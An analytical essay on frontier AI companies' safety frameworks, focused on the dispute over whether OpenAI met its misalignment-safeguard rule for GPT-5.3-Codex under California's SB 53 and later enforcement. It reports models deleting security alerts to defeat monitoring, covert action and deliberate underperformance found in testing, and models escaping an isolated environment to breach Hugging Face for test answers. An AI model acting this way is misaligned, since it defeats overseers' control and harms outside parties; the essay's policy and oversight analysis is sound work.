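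Karnofsky has a point that a strict rule can make testing less honest if the company bound by it also decides when it applies, and that a softer rule may produce franker reports. But Anthropic could also have kept the pause and dealt with the pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. His argument supports that remedy at least as well as the one Anthropic chose.

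Kaplan's reason is competition, and the critics mostly accept the facts. Gallagher writes that the RSP failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. The Center for AI Safety replies that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. It also points out that Anthropic was gaining over a million users a day at the time. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But it had competitors in 2023 as well, and a pause was always going to hurt Anthropic most when rivals were close, so the promise was of little use unless it held then.

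### Whether self-written rules become the weakest rules

Gallagher concludes from these cases that a system of self-authored rules "will converge on the weakest rules". Gallagher's proposed explanation is that a strict rule puts a company at a disadvantage, so companies with strict rules relax them until they match their least careful competitor. Anthropic's stated reasons fit this almost exactly, and the wording of other frameworks fits too. OpenAI's 2025 clause on adjusting safeguards refers to what rivals have released, and Google says in its framework that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. As far as is known, xAI gave up its numerical limit without any pressure from regulators.

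The evidence for full convergence is weaker. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for "a comparatively established safety framework", while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. If all the companies were approaching the same low standard, the differences between them should be shrinking, and these changes in rank do not show that. OpenAI's 2025 framework still contained its promise to halt development of a Critical model, and Google added detail to its rule on updated models after the Deep Think case. Watchtower's record is also selective, because it collects violations and weakened promises, and a company that quietly keeps its promises produces no case. The record supports the narrower claim that companies tend to give up the promises that could stop or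 delay a release.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees an advantage in a law that does not prescribe what a framework must contain. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. For example, if a legislature had copied xAI's limit into law in 2025, developers would now have to pass a test that AI Lab Watch thought almost irrelevant to the worst risks. Brown's argument about computation also supports Ball's view, since a testing standard from 2023 would soon have understated what users could get from a model.

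Yet the 2026 cases raised almost no technical questions that lawmakers could not have kept up with. The dispute with Google is about whether it tested an updated model before releasing it. xAI released a model that failed a test xAI itself had chosen, and Anthropic cited competition rather than new evidence that its thresholds were wrong. A law could require companies to publish a risk assessment on the day of release and explain any threshold that a model had failed, while letting engineers set the thresholds. Such a law would have settled the question about Google and required xAI to explain its 71.9% result, but only a rule about the substance of safety policies could have preserved Anthropic's pause.

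Gallagher grants that Ball is probably right about policymakers, but argues that the companies should not write the standards either. Independent audits would not be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find that it had complied. Gallagher's model is American accounting, in which a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who answered the complaint about the White House pledges, have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would define the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Neither the companies nor legislators would draft the standards. But if developers could choose among the private bodies, the lenient ones might attract the most clients, and the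 government would need its own way to check whether the outcomes had been achieved.

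## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the responses of companies, press and regulators

The two sides in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex agree on most of the facts but disagree about what the rule required, whereas the Google and xAI cases were mostly about what the companies had done. The dispute mattered more than usual because SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, had been in force for only five weeks, and Fortune reported that the case might become the law's first test.

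OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). A model has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests, and OpenAI could not rule it out.

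### One clause and two readings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets four requirements for models rated High in cybersecurity. The third calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (deception or sabotage by the model itself) for "large-scale" internal deployment. The clause sets no condition on the model's autonomy, and The Midas Project concluded that the High rating was enough to trigger it.

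The clause covers use inside the company, not public release, so the accusation is strictly that OpenAI's own staff used the model widely without the required protections. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI did not argue that its internal use was small.

OpenAI's defence was in the system card. In the introduction, it wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Later, on what Gallagher identifies as page 29, it added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company wrote that it had meant that misalignment safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to complete something like a cyberattack.

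The phrase was already in OpenAI's framework, in the same row of the table, in the column that describes the risk. There OpenAI warned that models able to get round its sandboxes and monitoring could, together with long-range autonomy, undermine its ability to control every other risk. If the safeguards are meant for that danger, it makes some sense to require them only when the danger is present. AI Lab Watch had also noticed the ambiguity in 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer.

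But if the cybersecurity clause also depended on autonomy, as OpenAI reads it, it would mostly repeat another part of the framework. A second table, on long-range autonomy, already proposes a misalignment safeguards report for any autonomous model rated High in any tracked category. The biology row, where models can also rate High, has no such clause, which suggests that OpenAI meant to treat cybersecurity differently. However, the second table lists the report only as a "potential response", so the clause may have been meant to make a tentative rule firm. On balance, The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though the text is ambiguous.

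The choice between the readings matters less because the appendix to which the clause refers offers several ways to meet the standard. One is to use evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously" in the way the threat model describes. So even on The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. On that reading OpenAI had to show that the model could not act alone, while on its own reading it had to do so only if there was reason to think that the model could.

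### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the card that it lacked robust evaluations and a threshold for long-range autonomy and "had to lean on proxy evaluations", such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson later said that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group's members. In 2025, AI Lab Watch had questioned whether OpenAI would measure autonomy at all, since the framework promised regular testing only for its main categories.

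The other results in the card are mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company. In Irregular's other tests, it sometimes stopped before finishing, often because it asked for hints or gave up against instructions. This behavior suggests that the model cannot run an attack by itself.

However, the model completed 80% of the scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor, which the company described as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours. In one simulation, it gained access to the system that recorded security alerts and deleted them before finishing. This is an example of a model defeating monitoring, the ability that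 the framework's risk column describes, though it is no sign of hidden aims because evading the defences was part of the exercise.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its case, because an earlier, less capable model already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Those tasks are easier than an undirected cyberattack, so the results do not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, though they make it harder to accept without evidence that it did not.

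OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It assumed the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model fell short on autonomy despite lacking a reliable test. Had it been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have applied under either reading of the requirement.

OpenAI also did not claim to have adequate safeguards. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed their actions only afterwards. The company acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report for internal use would require, but believed it showed that the model had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, likewise found low but nonzero rates of covert action, and occasional deliberate underperformance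 on tests of its knowledge. OpenAI could have used these findings to argue under the appendix that the model was well enough aligned, but it instead argued that the safeguards were not required.

The case against OpenAI is therefore fairly strong, and the missing proof is its strongest point. A regulator could still accept that the company had followed an honest reading of a badly drafted rule.

### The first responses

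OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Calvin, Mowshowitz and Adler had all criticised OpenAI before, but anyone could check their reading against the public text.

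The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This is a good point whichever reading is right. OpenAI could have amended the framework under SB 53, but it instead explained its intended meaning in the report on the model that prompted the question. It did disclose its interpretation on the day of release, however, and outsiders would have had much less information without that note.

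Fortune updated its story on the day of publication. It moved OpenAI's statement of compliance higher, changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim, and explained that the note in the system card was meant to clarify the framework's wording. The changes made the article fairer to OpenAI without withdrawing any part of the allegation.

The California Attorney General's Office, which enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency. It said it could not comment on any potential or ongoing investigation, so its refusal to confirm or deny one is not evidence either way.

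### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

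Tyler Johnston argued that OpenAI's defence from February no longer held. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Fortune, which misspelled his surname as "Johnson"), he said that a model that could do this "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". He said the model had worked independently over a weekend, trying one line of attack after another. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, so both conditions it had insisted on in February now appeared to be met.

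This argument is persuasive about the July models, except that the clause applies to large-scale internal deployment, and a test in an isolated environment may not count as that. To settle this, OpenAI would have had to say how widely its staff were using the two models for other work.

The breach does not settle whether the February release complied with the framework, which requires each model to be judged on the evidence available at the time. GPT-5.3-Codex was a different and weaker model, and a later system's abilities are poor evidence of what an earlier one could do. Settling the question would take better tests of GPT-5.3-Codex itself, or a ruling that OpenAI's proxy tests were not enough. The breach did show that the danger in the framework's risk column was real, and that the lack of a reliable test of autonomy was a serious gap.

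It also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, where the company's promise to halt development applied. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, they had, but conceded that the threshold is vague. It refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones in this breach may not have been severe enough. But severity matters for only half of the definition. A model also counts as Critical if, given a general goal, it devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, though the framework does not specify how new the strategy or how well defended the target must be.

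Calvin thought the internal model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said if it was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The company did not answer Fortune's question about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI changed its rules and practices several times in 2026, and some of the changes resemble what The Midas Project had asked for, but that does not mean the group caused them. Even OpenAI's promise to clarify the disputed clause appeared in the system card on the day of release, before the group complained.

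OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. These safeguards are close to the protection that critics had found missing in February, but OpenAI attributed them to its own experience with the model.

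In August Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, and the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Managing frontier AI risk, published in November, gave a longer account. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. The first review covers the stage at issue in the Codex dispute. The summer's incidents are enough to explain the change, and nothing published links it to the February complaint.

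In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, which gave monitors their clearest new target. The company promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks. OpenAI thus brought harmful manipulation back into one of its frameworks about a year after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

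In September The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had assigned no tiers in its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did report results under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just made prominent.

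OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". Its response does not explain why the tiers are missing. The company may have assigned them privately, in which case the dispute would be about its duty to publish them. This complaint is easier to check than the February one because a reader can look for the tiers in three system cards without having to interpret what a clause was meant to say.

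The second framework also complicates the legal position. In February The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. By July Nolan was describing it as a voluntary commitment, and in September Nolan and Forlini identified the newer document as the one the law required. If that is right, OpenAI now has an arrangement similar to Anthropic's, with one document to meet the law's requirements and another for its more detailed promises. A monitor now has to establish which document is legally binding before it can say that a broken promise was also illegal.

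OpenAI also rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and released it. The 2025 framework allowed the release only if the company had first specified safeguards that met its Critical standard. The rating at least shows that OpenAI was willing to use the top level of its scale, which it had declined to discuss in July.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

Official action began with the breach. Duball dates the start of California's investigation to September in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was formally investigating the Hugging Face incident and also monitoring the AI industry's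 compliance with California law.

California sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleged that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accused the company of making deceptive safety claims.

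These allegations overlap with the claims The Midas Project had made since February, because both concern safeguards for models that OpenAI uses or tests internally. But the state presented its suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, and it opened its investigation after a breach that OpenAI itself had disclosed. No regulator is known to have ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, and no public evidence shows that the group's analysis prompted the investigation or the suit. At most, the state could argue that OpenAI had warning, because the February complaint put the missing safeguards on record five months before the breach.

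OpenAI also changed its public position on California's AI law. In August it said the law should go further, though it had lobbied against the legislation the year before (Fortune, 2026). One expert suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. OpenAI made the request a month after the breach, which again is a more likely cause than the complaint from February.

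### The tracker's reception and OpenAI's subpoena

Journalists have made more visible use of the group's work than regulators have. Fortune reported the group's accusations in February and September and quoted Johnston as an expert in July. In February its reporters attributed the central claim to the group, but in September they stated in their own words that the tiers were missing. Watchtower itself gets little credit. Nolan's articles in February and July name The Midas Project but never mention the dashboard, much as the press had done with Anthropic's deleted pledges in 2025. Gallagher's description of the tracker comes from the organisation that runs it, so it doesn't show how outsiders regard the tracker.

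The most forceful challenge to the group came from OpenAI, before the Codex dispute. In 2025 the company was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure. It subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including The Midas Project and Calvin's employer, Encode. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of the journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others the group had discussed the restructuring with, and denied that Musk funded the group. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the criticism mainly by discussing Encode. He said subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

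The subpoena's demand for the group's contacts went well beyond a narrow question about Musk's money, which would have been easy to defend because it is fair to ask who funds a watchdog. The demand could discourage the current and former employees who are best placed to say whether a company has kept its rules. Such people matter most in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the company holds the decisive evidence. However, the subpoena cannot have been retaliation for the Codex complaint, because it concerned the restructuring and came months earlier.
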